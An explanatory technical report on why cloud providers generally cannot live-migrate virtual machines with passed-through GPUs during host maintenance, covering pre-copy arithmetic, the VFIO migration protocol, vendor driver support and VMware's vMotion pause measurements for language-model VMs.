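# Limits on live migration of GPU virtual machines during host maintenance

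## How a cloud provider services a host while customers' machines run on it

Live migration moves a running virtual machine from one physical server to another with only a brief pause. Cloud providers use it to empty a server before they update or repair it, so that their customers' work continues elsewhere. It generally fails for virtual machines that directly control a GPU, the type of processor that trains and runs most large AI models. A provider usually has to stop or reboot those virtual machines to service the servers they run on.

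A host is a physical server in a cloud data centre. Most customers rent only part of a host, as a virtual machine (VM), or guest. A VM is a software-defined computer that has its own operating system and shares the host's processors and memory with other VMs. The hypervisor is the host software that runs the VMs and keeps them apart from each other and from the host. Google and DigitalOcean, a smaller provider, use KVM, a hypervisor that is part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Microsoft's cloud, Azure, uses Microsoft's own hypervisor with a modified version of Windows. Every host also contains firmware, which is software stored in hardware components such as the motherboard, network card or GPU.

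A hypervisor can present a VM with a software version of a device and pass each request on to the real one. With GPU passthrough, the provider instead gives the VM direct control of a physical GPU. The hypervisor no longer handles the GPU's work, so the VM gets close to the hardware's full speed.

Host patching matters to AI developers because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are held in the memory of these rented machines. Running a model requires full access to its decrypted weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), and developers often run models on a cloud provider's VMs and GPUs. Someone who takes over the hypervisor can ordinarily read a guest's memory. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to encrypt and isolate that memory, partly protects against this, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a host administrator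 reading guest memory among the threats it addresses. A flaw made public in November 2026 let researchers read about 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory from inside their own VM, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026); nobody has reported an attack that used it. An AI developer renting such a VM could not have installed the fix. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, for example, the provider patches everything from the host operating system and virtualization layer down, and the customer patches only the guest operating system and the applications on it.

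### Ways to service an occupied host

Microsoft typically rolls out security patches to Azure's hosts every month. A provider can make such changes to a host that is running customers' VMs in five ways: patch the host in place, pause the VMs briefly, live-migrate them, reboot the host with the VMs on it, or stop the VMs and restart them elsewhere.

Patching in place disturbs customers least. In hot patching, as Microsoft describes it, the provider loads a corrected version of a function into the running host software and redirects every new call to it while the VMs keep running. Google used this method twice in the summer of 2026 to fix KVM flaws that could have let an attacker break out of a VM and into the host. In its *Security bulletins* (2026) for July and August, Google Cloud told customers to expect no downtime or reboots, and that they didn't need to take any action on the VMs that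 Google manages. DigitalOcean fixed the November flaw in the same way. Hot patching suits small corrections but cannot handle complex changes, such as a new layout for data that the running kernel already holds in memory.

For larger changes, the provider can suspend the VMs in the host's memory, restart the host's operating system without clearing that memory, and then resume the VMs. This is a form of live update, which updates the host's system software without moving its VMs. According to Microsoft's maintenance guide for Azure, the pause usually lasts less than 10 seconds. A rarer mechanism takes about 30 seconds, and Microsoft limits it to once every 18 months for general-purpose VMs. The VMs lose no data, but their clocks need correcting afterwards.

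Live migration moves the VMs to a different host and leaves the original empty, so the provider can do any maintenance on it, including replacing parts. This requires spare capacity, because another host must have room for the VMs before they can be moved. *Virtual machine preserving host updates for zero day patching in public cloud* (Schwartz, Hepkin and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Microsoft, calls this capacity "turn space". A large cloud also holds millions of VMs, and moving all of them may take too long when a patch is urgent.

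Rebooting the host with its VMs still assigned to it needs no spare capacity, but it takes every VM down. Schwartz and colleagues put the downtime on the order of ten minutes and note that the VMs also lose whatever their workloads had cached in memory. Providers still resort to it. Guyot reported in *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (2026) that hosting companies began rebooting their servers after the October 2026 disclosure of PwnEscape, another flaw that lets a VM break out of a KVM host.

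The remaining option is to stop the VM and start it again on a host that already has the update. Like a reboot, this erases the VM's memory. It can also erase local data. For example, when Azure redeploys a VM this way, the VM loses its temporary disk, and its public IP address changes unless the customer has reserved a fixed one.

The method a provider picks depends mostly on what the update changes. Microsoft says it uses the least disruptive method available. Most of its updates do not affect VMs, and those that do almost always use the pause of under 10 seconds, so Azure does not usually install patches by live migration. Google uses live migration more. The reasons for moving a VM listed in Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* include security patches, updates to the host operating system and to the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine), work on a data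 centre's network or power supply, and hardware that shows signs of failing.

### Live migration in three stages

At Google, a migration starts with a signal, such as a warning of hardware failure or a file change indicating a new BIOS version. Google's cluster management software schedules the move, within limits such as how many of one customer's VMs may migrate at once. It notifies the guest, waits, selects a target host and has that host set up an empty VM. The two hosts authenticate each other before any data passes between them. The move then has three stages, which Google calls source brownout, blackout and target brownout.

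During the source brownout, the VM still runs on the old host while Google copies its memory to the new one. The guest keeps writing to memory that Google has already copied, so the hypervisor has to track which parts have changed. *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Clark, Fraser and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to do this for Xen, an open-source hypervisor. Xen marks all of the guest's memory pages, which are blocks of 4 KB each, as read-only. The guest's first write to a page then triggers a fault, which hands control to Xen. Xen adds the page to a list and lets the write proceed. At the end of a round of copying, the list holds the pages to send again. This method, called pre-copy, copies the whole memory once and then makes ever smaller passes over whatever changed during the previous pass.

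During the blackout, the VM runs on neither host. Once further rounds of copying yield diminishing returns, Google stops the VM and sends the rest of its state. Google states that the disruption typically lasts much less than 1 second, but this is not a guarantee. In the same documentation, Google warns that the guest's clock may appear to jump forward by up to 5 seconds, and also covers blackouts longer than that.

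During the target brownout, the VM runs on the new host with support from the old host. Network equipment may keep sending traffic to the old host, which forwards it until the equipment is updated with the VM's new location. Google then deletes the old host's copy of the VM.

A failure during migration need not harm the guest. In the design of Clark and colleagues, the copy on the old host remains the authoritative one until the new host confirms that it has received a complete and consistent image. If anything goes wrong before then, the VM resumes on the old host. Post-copy, the main alternative to pre-copy, lacks this protection. The VM starts on the new host almost at once and fetches its memory across the network as it needs it. No page crosses the network twice, but a failure midway can destroy data because neither host has a full copy. *Seamless Transitions* (Attar-Khorasani, Sherpa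 and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, concludes that this risk is why almost no production system uses post-copy.

### The arithmetic of pre-copy

Whether pre-copy works depends on a race between two speeds. Let V be the size of the VM's memory, D the rate at which the guest changes it, and B the bandwidth between the hosts. The first round sends all of V and takes V/B seconds. In that time the guest changes D × V/B of its memory, which is V(D/B). The second round sends this amount, and the guest again changes a fraction D/B of it. After n rounds, the data left to send is

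V(D/B)ⁿ

which shrinks only if D is smaller than B. Wang, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Virtual Machine Migration Planning in Software-Defined Networks*, use this model and derive the total time from it: the rounds form a geometric series whose sum comes close to V/(B − D).

For example, a VM with 256 GB of memory might change 1 GB every second while the link carries 12.5 GB/s (100 gigabits per second). The ratio of the change rate to the link speed, D/B, is then 0.08, so each round of copying leaves 8% as much data to copy as the previous round left.

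| Step | Data sent | Time taken | Data changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 256 GB | 20.5 s | 20.5 GB |
| Round 2 | 20.5 GB | 1.6 s | 1.6 GB |
| Round 3 | 1.6 GB | 0.13 s | 0.13 GB |
| Pause | 0.13 GB | about 0.01 s | none |

The transfer takes a little over 22 seconds, and the guest is frozen for roughly 10 milliseconds of that time. Copying the same VM without pre-copy would freeze it for 20.5 seconds.

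The 10 milliseconds include only the time to copy memory. *Energy Efficient Cloud Control and Pricing in Geographically Distributed Data Centers* (2018) estimates the pause as V·Dⁿ/Bⁿ⁺¹ plus the time the VM needs to resume on the new host, and cites an error of under 7% for this estimate. More rounds of copying do not reduce the resume time, so eventually they barely shorten the pause.

On a slower link of 1.25 GB/s, D for the same VM is still below B, but the ratio of D to B rises to 0.8. Pre-copy then needs about 34 rounds and 17 minutes to reduce the memory left to copy to 0.13 GB, and the pause is around 100 milliseconds. If the guest changes memory faster than the link can carry it, the rounds never converge. Clark and colleagues conclude that all the pre-copying is then in vain and that one should stop the VM immediately and copy it. A gentler option is to slow the guest's processors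 until D falls below B, which slows the customer's work for as long as the migration lasts.

The model treats D as constant, but in real guests it varies. Programs tend to write to the same pages repeatedly, and a page that changes a thousand times in one round still needs sending only once. Clark and colleagues use the term "writable working set" for pages that change too often to be worth copying early. They measured it by running several standard workloads in a VM with 512 MB of memory and reading the list of changed pages every 50 milliseconds. Pre-copy can transfer everything outside this set while the VM runs, but the set itself must be copied during the pause. A large VM that keeps rewriting a small part of its memory can therefore be easier to move than a smaller one that constantly rewrites most of its memory. Wang and colleagues expect most moves to be easy, since in a working data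 centre the rate of change is usually much lower than the available bandwidth.

### How routine live migration has become

Live migration was developed partly for host maintenance. Clark and colleagues, at the universities of Cambridge and Copenhagen, wanted administrators to be able to move VMs off a machine and take it out of service without disturbing users. They moved a server for the multiplayer game Quake 3 with 60 milliseconds of downtime, and a VM running a standard web-server benchmark with 210 milliseconds. VMware, a maker of virtualization software, already sold a similar feature. Google brought live migration to its public cloud in November 2013. Before then, it had shut down whole zones for scheduled maintenance, along with the customers' VMs in them. The Register covered the change in *Google grants cloud servers IMMORTALITY (during maintenance)* (2013).

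Google's paper *VM Live Migration At Scale* (2018) reports more than 1,000,000 live migrations a month. The median migration paused its VM for 50 milliseconds, and one in a hundred paused it for more than 300 milliseconds. The paper lists critical security fixes among the reasons for making changes to hosts so often. These are Google's own measurements from its production fleet, and they are old, but they are consistent with the pause it promises customers today.

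Microsoft is more cautious about the pause, which it says typically lasts no more than 5 seconds, and it describes live migration on Azure as a best-effort service that occasionally fails. It also says that more than 90% of the VMs on its rental fleet are eligible. Because that figure is a share of VMs, one with eight GPUs counts the same as a small web server, so the figure is a poor guide to how much of the hardware that AI developers use supports live migration.

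Cloud providers often exclude VMs with AI hardware from live migration. Google requires every VM with a GPU attached to stop for host maintenance, and Azure excludes its N series GPU VMs from live migration. Google also does not live-migrate VMs that use TPUs, its own AI chips, or most of its Confidential VMs, which encrypt guest memory to protect it from a compromised host. A developer who chooses a Confidential VM to protect model weights therefore usually gives up live migration.

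## Why a virtual machine with a passed-through GPU cannot be moved while running

To move a running VM, the hypervisor has to recreate its memory, processor registers and device state on the new host. An ordinary VM's devices, such as a virtual network card, are software running on the host, so the hypervisor can easily copy their state. A passed-through GPU, however, keeps its state in its own hardware. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* lists live migration with GPU passthrough as unsupported but gives no reason. Passthrough creates five obstacles, some much harder to remove than others.

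### The GPU's internal state

The guest's driver loads programs into the GPU, places commands in its queues and collects the results. Passthrough bypasses the hypervisor, as AMD describes, so the hypervisor has no record of what the GPU is doing.

To continue a job that is running on one GPU, a second GPU would need the first one's state. This includes the weights and intermediate results in its memory, the configuration in its registers, and the commands waiting in its queues. The GPU may also be running thousands of threads of a kernel (here, a program that runs on the GPU, not the core of an operating system), each at its own position in the program. The hypervisor would need to capture all of this as it stood at a single instant, and it has no general way to do so because the layout differs between GPU designs. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (Belkhiri and Dagenais,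 2024) lists this diversity and closed-source drivers, such as NVIDIA's, among the main difficulties for anyone outside the vendor who tries to virtualize a GPU.

A running kernel is hard to interrupt, even for the GPU's vendor. Interrupting work has much higher overhead on a GPU than on an ordinary processor, according to Belkhiri and Dagenais, because a GPU has more cores and more state to save. gMig, a research system that migrates virtual Intel GPUs, avoids interruption by waiting for the GPU to finish its current tasks. Attar-Khorasani and colleagues consider that impractical for long-running GPU work. NVIDIA's Pascal generation could already pause a kernel between two instructions instead of waiting for it to finish. A vendor that can do this could presumably also save the paused kernel's state, but a hypervisor can do neither without the vendor's help.

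The amount of data is also an obstacle. Suppose a VM has eight GPUs with 200 GB of memory each, or 1.6 TB in total. Copying it all would take 128 seconds over a 100-gigabit link and 32 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. Pre-copy could transfer most of it while the VM is still running, but only if something records which parts of the GPU's memory have changed since the last round. The hypervisor can't do this because a GPU's writes to its own memory don't go through the page tables that the hypervisor controls. Unless the GPU keeps the record itself, all 1.6 TB has to be copied while the VM is paused.

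A record of changes to GPU memory would help with inference more than with training. Training rewrites the weights at every step, so most of the memory would soon need copying again. Inference does not change the weights and mainly changes the working data for current requests.

### Memory writes that bypass the processor

The GPU also writes to the VM's ordinary memory on the host through direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor. A DMA write doesn't cause the fault that normally alerts the hypervisor to a changed page. If the GPU changes a page after the hypervisor has copied it, the hypervisor doesn't send it again, and the VM resumes on the new host with out-of-date data and no error message.

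QEMU, the program that runs the VMs on many KVM hosts, used to block migration when nothing could track a device's writes. QEMU's *vfio/migration* describes a change that allows migration by treating every page the device could have written to as changed. This is safe, but all those pages must be copied again while the VM is paused, so pre-copy no longer shortens the pause. The 256 GB VM in the earlier example, with its 12.5 GB/s link, would freeze for about 20 seconds instead of roughly 10 milliseconds.

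Better tracking can come from the device or from the IOMMU, the hardware that translates and restricts a device's access to memory. A device that supports tracking logs its own DMA writes and reports them as a bitmap with one bit per page. For devices without such a log, an IOMMU with dirty tracking can do the same job. It looks up the address of every DMA write in its own page table and sets a bit in the entry for that page. The hypervisor reads and clears these "dirty bits" after each round of copying, then adds the marked pages to the list of those that the guest's processors have changed.

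Most of the software for this now exists. Linux has had IOMMU dirty tracking since version 6.7, as Joao notes in *[PATCH RFCv2 0/8] vfio/iommufd*, and QEMU's *vfio queue* (2024) records the merge that let QEMU use it. QEMU's documentation still describes IOMMU tracking as unavailable, but this appears out of date. DMA tracking is therefore no longer a reason to rule out migration on hosts with suitable processors.

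It doesn't guarantee a short pause, though. Williamson (2024), in *Unleashing VFIO's Potential*, notes that a device on a 16-lane PCIe 6.0 connection can write 128 GB/s. That is ten times what the 12.5 GB/s link can carry, and enough to overwrite 256 GB of memory in two seconds. Pre-copy would never converge at that rate. AI jobs probably don't sustain anything close to it, since they keep most of their working data on the GPU, but a provider can't count on that for every customer. The provider also can't fall back on post-copy, which fetches memory after the move, because QEMU doesn't support it for passed-through devices and most devices can't wait for a page that hasn't arrived.

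### A driver set up for one particular GPU

When the guest boots, its GPU driver identifies the device, reads its properties and builds records based on them. The driver then relies on the same device staying in place until the next reboot. After a move, it would have to keep working with a different physical GPU that matched the old one closely enough for all those records to remain valid.

OpenStack is open-source software for running a cloud. Under the design in its *Live migrate VFIO devices using kernel variant drivers*, OpenStack assumes that a type of device can't be migrated unless an administrator has marked it as migratable. It then looks for a target host with a similar device free for each one that the VM uses. A provider therefore needs idle GPUs of the right model before it can begin a migration, and these are much more expensive to keep in reserve than idle processors and memory.

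Firmware may make it harder to match the target to the source. Providers often empty a host to install new firmware, so the target may already run a newer version. The vendor would then have to ensure that the new version can load state saved by the old one.

Another option is to unplug the device before the move and attach a different one afterwards. OpenStack already does this with some network ports, which the guest can set up again on arrival. Unplugging a GPU destroys the contents of its memory, so an application using it would fail. The method suits a GPU that is idle during the move.

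### Connections to other GPUs and other machines

VMs for large AI jobs have many passed-through devices, and migration has to work for all of them at once. At Crusoe, an AI cloud provider, a VM on one type of server gets eight AMD GPUs, several virtual network cards and a set of local drives, according to Crusoe's *Virtualizing AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs with AMD Pensando Pollara 400 AI NIC*.

These devices can also write directly to one another's memory (peer-to-peer DMA). The hypervisor can't stop them all at the same instant, so a GPU that is still running might write to a network card that has already stopped. To prevent this, the hypervisor first puts every device into a state in which it starts no new peer-to-peer transfers but still accepts incoming ones. According to QEMU's *VFIO device migration*, a VM with several passed-through devices can migrate only if every one of them supports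 this state.

Drives and network cards are closer to meeting the condition than GPUs are. The NVMe standard for solid-state drives now includes the core commands for live migration, and *[RFC PATCH 0/4] Add new VFIO PCI driver for NVMe devices* proposes a Linux driver that uses them. Linux has supported migration for NVIDIA's network cards since version 5.18.

Some of a VM's connections depend on equipment outside the VM. NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and NVSwitch chips route the traffic among them. If a provider splits one server's eight GPUs between two VMs, NVIDIA requires the provider to partition the switches and write custom software to manage them. The target host would need a matching partition before the VM arrived. In NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, NVLink also joins GPUs in different servers, so moving one server's VM out of the rack would break those connections.

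AI jobs generally exchange data between machines using remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving either machine's processors. Each end of an RDMA connection is a "queue pair" that belongs to a particular network card and holds the address of the queue pair at the other end. If one VM moves, the VMs connected to it keep sending to an endpoint that no longer exists, and the connections eventually fail.

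*MigrOS* (2020), a research system for moving containers (isolated groups of programs that share an operating system) rather than VMs, fixes this by adding two states to the queue pair. The queue pair on the moving side enters a "stopped" state. If its partner sends a message during the move, the partner's queue pair enters a "paused" state, then resumes when it receives the new address after the move. RDMA connections can therefore survive a move if both ends support these states.

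When a model trains on many machines, the GPUs exchange results at every step, and none can go far into the next step until the slowest has finished. If one VM freezes for 32 seconds, a job on 1,000 GPUs stops for 32 seconds. The pause uses up almost nine GPU-hours, compared with a few minutes of GPU time if only that VM had stopped.

### Encrypted and attested state

Confidential computing deliberately prevents the host from reading a VM's state, whereas the other obstacles arise because GPUs were not designed to expose their state to the host. A hypervisor that copies a confidential VM's memory gets encrypted data, and the key stays inside the source host's processor. No other host can use the copy unless trusted hardware on both hosts transfers the key or re-encrypts the data for the destination.

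Processor vendors can build support for live-migrating confidential VMs. The Confidential VMs that Google Cloud live-migrates use AMD's SEV encryption and run on its N2D and C3D machine series. Neither series has a GPU as standard, and adding one brings further difficulties. Linux 6.19 introduced encryption for the connection between a confidential VM and its devices, so that the host can neither read the traffic nor insert data into it, as KernelNewbies explains in *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026). KernelNewbies lists AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX as the kinds of confidential VM that can use this encryption, and Google live-migrates neither kind.

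Before a confidential VM sends secrets to a GPU, it checks signed evidence of the GPU's identity and firmware, a process called attestation. A GPU on another host has a different identity and different keys. The VM would have to attest the new GPU and agree on new keys with it partway through the migration, so software inside the VM would have to take part.

Besides requiring engineering that has not been done, live migration conflicts with keeping model weights secret from the host, because an interface that reads out a GPU's memory also lets the host copy the weights. For a confidential GPU, the vendor would have to encrypt the saved state so that only another attested GPU could load it.

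### The VFIO migration protocol

VFIO is the Linux framework that gives a VM direct access to a physical device. In its migration protocol, a driver written for the particular device extracts the device's state and later restores it, and QEMU carries the data between hosts without interpreting it.

According to Williamson, who maintains VFIO, no Linux kernel driver ever adopted the first version of the protocol, and the developers removed it because it was too complicated. They defined the current version in 2022. Its states appear in the kernel's main VFIO header file, Williamson's */linux/include/uapi/linux/vfio.h* (2012), which other developers have since extended.

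| State | What happens on the device |
|---|---|
| Running | The device works normally. |
| Pre-copy (optional) | The device works normally while the driver sends its state and tracks changes to it. |
| Peer-to-peer quiet (optional) | The device keeps running but starts no new transfers to other devices. |
| Stop | The device performs no DMA, raises no interrupts and changes nothing internally. |
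| Stop-and-copy | The device stays stopped while the driver sends the remaining state. |
| Resuming | The device on the new host stays stopped while the driver loads the state. |
| Error | The device has failed and needs a reset. |

In a full migration, QEMU first switches the running device to pre-copy, and the driver begins sending the device's state while the guest keeps running. The driver also estimates how much data is left. Once that amount is small enough to send within the pause QEMU allows, QEMU stops the guest's processors and puts the devices into the peer-to-peer quiet state. It then moves them to stop-and-copy and sends the rest.

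Meanwhile, the device on the new host is in the resuming state, loading data as it arrives. The driver checks that the data is complete and consistent, and must reject the migration if it is not. If the check passes, the device goes through the quiet state and starts running. If the migration fails, QEMU sets the original device running again.

A driver has to support stop-and-copy. Pre-copy is optional because, according to the Linux kernel's *vfio* commit that defined the protocol, the developers expected that most of the drivers they knew of wouldn't implement it. The lack of pre-copy hardly matters for a network card with little internal state, but with a GPU, the pause then includes the time to copy all the memory the VM uses on the card.

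The protocol needs a device-specific driver because VFIO's standard driver handles only what all PCI devices have in common, such as interrupts, resets and the regions of memory through which software communicates with the device. PCI has no general command to export or import a device's internal state. Williamson's 2024 list of devices with migration drivers in the kernel covers network cards and accelerators for tasks such as encryption, but no GPUs. The kernel had a VFIO driver for NVIDIA's Grace-based GPUs at the time, but Williamson lists it as a driver that adjusts the device's memory regions, separately from those that support migration.

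### Intel's Xe driver as a worked example

Intel has since written such a driver for GPUs. Winiarski (2025), in *[PATCH v3 00/28] vfio/xe*, describes what it has to save:

- the state of the GPU's firmware, including the controller that schedules its work
- the table of addresses through which the GPU finds its data
- the device's registers
- the video memory, which the driver copies in pieces because it can be larger than the host's free memory

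Intel's driver relies on SR-IOV for migration and doesn't migrate a whole passed-through GPU. SR-IOV is a standard that lets one physical device appear as several "virtual functions", each of which a VM can control directly. The host keeps the "physical function", which manages the virtual ones. This lets Intel's host driver pause one virtual function and read its state while the VM has direct access to it. With ordinary passthrough of the entire GPU, no vendor driver on the host can do this. A provider that wanted migration would have to give up ordinary passthrough, although it could in principle assign all of a GPU's capacity to a single virtual function.

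The migration cannot be fully hidden from the guest's driver, because the guest's virtual function shares one set of GPU addresses with the card's other virtual functions and may get a different range on the new GPU. Before resuming, the driver corrects or reissues any commands that contain old addresses. Intel had already put the code for this into Linux and into its drivers for other operating systems.

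The driver decides whether the source and destination GPUs are compatible by comparing their PCI device IDs and revisions. It doesn't offer pre-copy, which copies memory while the virtual machine is still running, because the GPUs it supports can't track which pages of memory have changed. The memory must therefore be copied while the virtual machine is paused, and changing the driver can't shorten that part of the pause.

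The third version of the patches added 3,948 lines across 43 files. Only 552 of those lines were in the main file of the VFIO driver, and most of the rest went into Intel's existing graphics driver to manage the saved data. This is a modest amount of code for a GPU driver, but writing it required knowledge of the firmware's internals. Intel had also already built the controls for pausing virtual functions.

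Winiarski reports in *[PATCH v6 0/4] vfio/xe* that the graphics developers had merged the first 24 patches by 25 November 2025. Airlie sent the remaining four to Linus Torvalds on 5 December (*[git pull] drm next part 2 for 6.19-rc1*, 2025) for inclusion in Linux 6.19, which came out in February 2026. The GPU families that Winiarski names, Panther Lake and Battlemage, are for laptops, desktops and workstations, but the large GPUs that train frontier models come mostly from NVIDIA and AMD.

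### What exists for NVIDIA and AMD data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA supports live migration for virtual GPUs (vGPUs), whose state its host software can save and restore, but not for passthrough. In 2024 the VFIO driver for its vGPUs was still separate from the main Linux kernel. NVIDIA is now trying to add vGPU support to the kernel in stages, which Wang (2025) sets out in *vGPU Upstream Plan*: start the GPU's firmware with vGPU enabled, then create virtual GPUs, then boot VMs that use them. In July 2026 NVIDIA was still submitting code for the first stage, according to Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v5 0/6] gpu*. Providers that want to migrate NVIDIA vGPUs will therefore depend on NVIDIA's separately distributed software for some time.

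It is unclear whether AMD has used its SR-IOV driver or VMware's DVX framework to make its data-centre GPUs migratable. The SR-IOV driver is for KVM hosts, and AMD's *Getting started with Virtualization* lists data-centre GPUs from the MI210X to the MI355X as supported. The host keeps a physical function, as it does with Intel's GPUs, so AMD has the foundation that a migration driver needs. DVX lets vendors add migration to hardware devices on hosts that run VMware's hypervisor, and AMD's *mi350 mi355 esxi dvx user guide v1.1* (2026) covers it. The AMD entry on Williamson's 2024 list was for Pensando networking hardware. Crusoe passes whole MI355X GPUs to its VMs.

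### Whether it would be worth building

None of the five obstacles makes migration physically impossible, but a provider cannot migrate a passed-through GPU without the vendor's cooperation. Vendors could write drivers that save a GPU's state, as Intel has done. At least some designs need new hardware to track changes in GPU memory, and migrating a confidential GPU requires a secure way to transfer its state to another GPU. For the largest jobs, however, whether anyone would use live migration matters more than whether it is possible.

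Google excludes its H4D machines, which use RDMA, from live migration. It says that moving one would severely slow the application and that restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state, is better. H4D machines are for scientific computing on CPUs, and Google's documentation gives no separate reason for excluding GPUs. But the same argument applies at least as well to AI training, where machines are just as tightly connected and there is more state to move.

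A training job on 1,024 GPUs might be spread over 128 VMs with eight GPUs each. If the provider has to patch every host and moves the VMs one at a time, pausing the job for 32 seconds each time, the job loses about 68 minutes. If the provider moves them all together, the job pauses once, but the provider needs 128 idle GPU hosts to receive them. Stopping the job, patching the hosts and restarting from a checkpoint also interrupts the work once, but needs no spare hosts. A checkpoint contains only what the job needs to continue, and it doesn't depend on the exact GPU, driver or firmware that produced it.

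The case against live migration is weaker for a VM that works alone. An engineer halfway through an experiment on a single GPU, or someone using a GPU for design work on a remote desktop, may have no recent checkpoint. Their VMs have less GPU memory to copy and no other VMs waiting on them, so live migration would cause little disruption and could save hours of work.

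## Virtual GPUs that can be moved, and how long the pause lasts

Some GPU VMs can already move while running. A virtual GPU (vGPU) depends on vendor software on the host, which can freeze one VM's GPU work, save its state and restore it on another host. NVIDIA calls its version the Virtual GPU Manager. Attar-Khorasani and colleagues describe the technique as mediated passthrough. The guest's driver still sends routine work straight to the GPU, so the VM keeps most of the hardware's speed, but the host software sets up the memory and queues that the guest uses. The host therefore has a record of which GPU resources belong to each VM, which it lacks with ordinary passthrough.

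A vGPU can be a whole GPU rather than a fraction of one. According to VMware, a VM can have two, four or eight full GPUs assigned to it as vGPUs, so a customer can in principle have both whole GPUs and live migration.

VMware's name for live migration is vMotion. VMware's *vMotion for NVIDIA GRID vGPU Virtual Machines* (2019) gives the order of events for a VM with a vGPU:

1. The hypervisor copies the VM's ordinary memory while the VM keeps running.
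2. It freezes the VM.
3. It saves the state of the VM's devices.
4. It sends that state to the new host, including the contents of the vGPU's memory.
5. It starts the VM on the new host and transfers the remaining pages of ordinary memory.

In this design, pre-copy covered only ordinary memory. Epping (2020) explains in *vGPUs and vMotion, why the long stun times?* that VMware could not track changes to a vGPU's memory, so it copied all of that memory while the VM was frozen. On a 10 Gb/s network, a VM using 2 GB of GPU memory froze for 16.5 seconds and one using 8 GB for 61.3 seconds. With 16 GB, the pause exceeded 100 seconds, the default limit after which VMware cancels the migration.

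A 10 Gb/s link can carry 8 GB in 6.4 seconds, so the network was not the main cause of the pause. With a newer GPU on a network of the same speed, VMware measured pauses of 12 seconds for 8 GB and 39 seconds for 32 GB. It also warned that pauses get longer when several VMs move at once, as happens when a provider empties a host.

### VMware's tests with language models

VMware Cloud Foundation 9.0, released in 2025, copies part of the GPU's memory before the pause. VMware reports that engineers at Broadcom, its owner, compared this version with the earlier vSphere 8.0 Update 3 by running Meta's Llama 3.1 language models in VMs with L40S or H100 GPUs. Migration traffic peaked at 69 Gb/s on the hosts' 100 Gb/s network cards.

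The new version cut the pause to between a third and a quarter of its former length. The largest VM, which had eight H100s with 640 GB of GPU memory in total, exceeded the 100-second pause limit on the old version, and the migration failed. It paused for 21 seconds on the new version. These results come from the vendor that sells the feature.

Most of the gain comes from copying the model's weights before the pause, since inference doesn't change them. VMware estimates that up to 70% of the data is static. During the pause, the hypervisor copies the rest, which consists of activations (intermediate results) and the KV cache (working data for requests in progress).

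VMware also credits the IOMMU's dirty bits, which record the GPU's writes to the VM's ordinary memory. This requires hosts with Intel Sapphire Rapids or AMD Milan processors, or later. The bits do not cover the GPU's own memory. VMware does not explain how vMotion identifies the static data there, but the information presumably comes from NVIDIA's software.

The last change is that the hypervisor in version 9.0 sends the saved GPU state through several threads instead of one, and makes fewer copies of it along the way. This probably made a large difference. At 69 Gb/s, all 640 GB would cross the network in 74 seconds, which is within the limit that the old version exceeded, so the old version must have sent data more slowly or also copied a lot of ordinary memory during the pause.

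### Checking the 21 seconds

The reported pause is close to what the network speed implies. If 30% of the GPU memory has to move while the VM is frozen, and 69 Gb/s is about 8.6 GB/s, then

0.30 × 640 GB ÷ 8.6 GB/s ≈ 22 seconds

The match is less conclusive than it looks, because 69 Gb/s was a peak and 70% was an upper estimate. *Enhanced VMotion for VGPU VMs in VCF 9.0* (Denneman, 2025) reports the same 21 seconds for a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights occupy 140 GB, or 22% of the memory on eight H100s. If this was the same test, much of the remaining 500 GB was either empty or held KV cache that, like the weights, was not changing. Copying all 500 GB during the pause would have frozen the VM for about 58 seconds.

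A provider therefore can't assume the 70/30 split holds on other machines. Even on identical hardware, a small model with a large, busy cache would pause for longer than a large model with a small cache.

A 21-second pause is about 400 times the 50-millisecond median that Google reported for VMs in general, and chatbot users would notice it. NVIDIA's *Users' sessions may freeze during vMotion migration of VMs configured with vGPU* suggests that administrators avoid such migrations during business hours or warn users beforehand. The pause is still shorter than shutting a model down and reloading it, which Denneman puts at 4 to 10 minutes, and migration also preserves the cache.

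### Training jobs and larger servers

Training removes most of this benefit because every step changes the weights and the optimiser state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. On the eight-H100 VM, one pass over the memory takes 74 seconds at the speed in VMware's tests, and a training step usually takes far less time.

In the pre-copy model, a job that rewrites 640 GB every 10 seconds has a change rate of 64 GB/s. Even a 400 Gb/s link carries only 50 GB/s, so the rounds of copying would never converge. The hardware allows much higher rates. *VSphere 8.0 Update 1 Enhancements for Accelerating Machine Learning Workloads* (Denneman, 2023) gives 900 GB/s for a single H100's NVLink connections. That is more than 100 times the network speed in the tests, and a GPU can write to its own memory even faster. Fine-tuning jobs that leave most of the weights frozen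 would be easier to migrate, because most of their memory behaves as it does in inference.

VMware says IOMMU tracking also works for training, but that claim applies to the VM's ordinary memory. Its published tests ran already trained models and did not include a training job.

Newer GPUs also have more memory. VMware mentions models with 140 GB, and the eight-GPU server in the earlier example had 200 GB per GPU. The table below repeats the calculation for these sizes, assuming that 30% of the memory has to move during the pause for inference workloads and all of it for training workloads. The 276 Gb/s columns assume a 400 Gb/s link running at 69% of its capacity, as the link in VMware's tests did.

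| GPU memory in the VM | Inference at 69 Gb/s | Training at 69 Gb/s | Inference at 276 Gb/s | Training at 276 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 GB | 22 s | 74 s | 6 s | 19 s |
| 1,120 GB | 39 s | 130 s | 10 s | 32 s |
| 1,600 GB | 56 s | 186 s | 14 s | 46 s |

On the slower network, both larger training VMs would exceed VMware's default limit, although an administrator can raise that limit. A faster network shortens every pause in proportion. All of these pauses are much longer than the sub-second pause of an ordinary VM.

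### Conditions and known failures

NVIDIA requires the source and destination hosts to have the same type of GPU, the same setting for error-correcting memory and the same NVLink layout. Closely related products count as different types. NVIDIA's *Live Migration* rules out moves between H100, H200 and H800 boards, and between the 80 GB and 94 GB variants of one board. A provider with a mixed fleet would need spare hosts for each variant.

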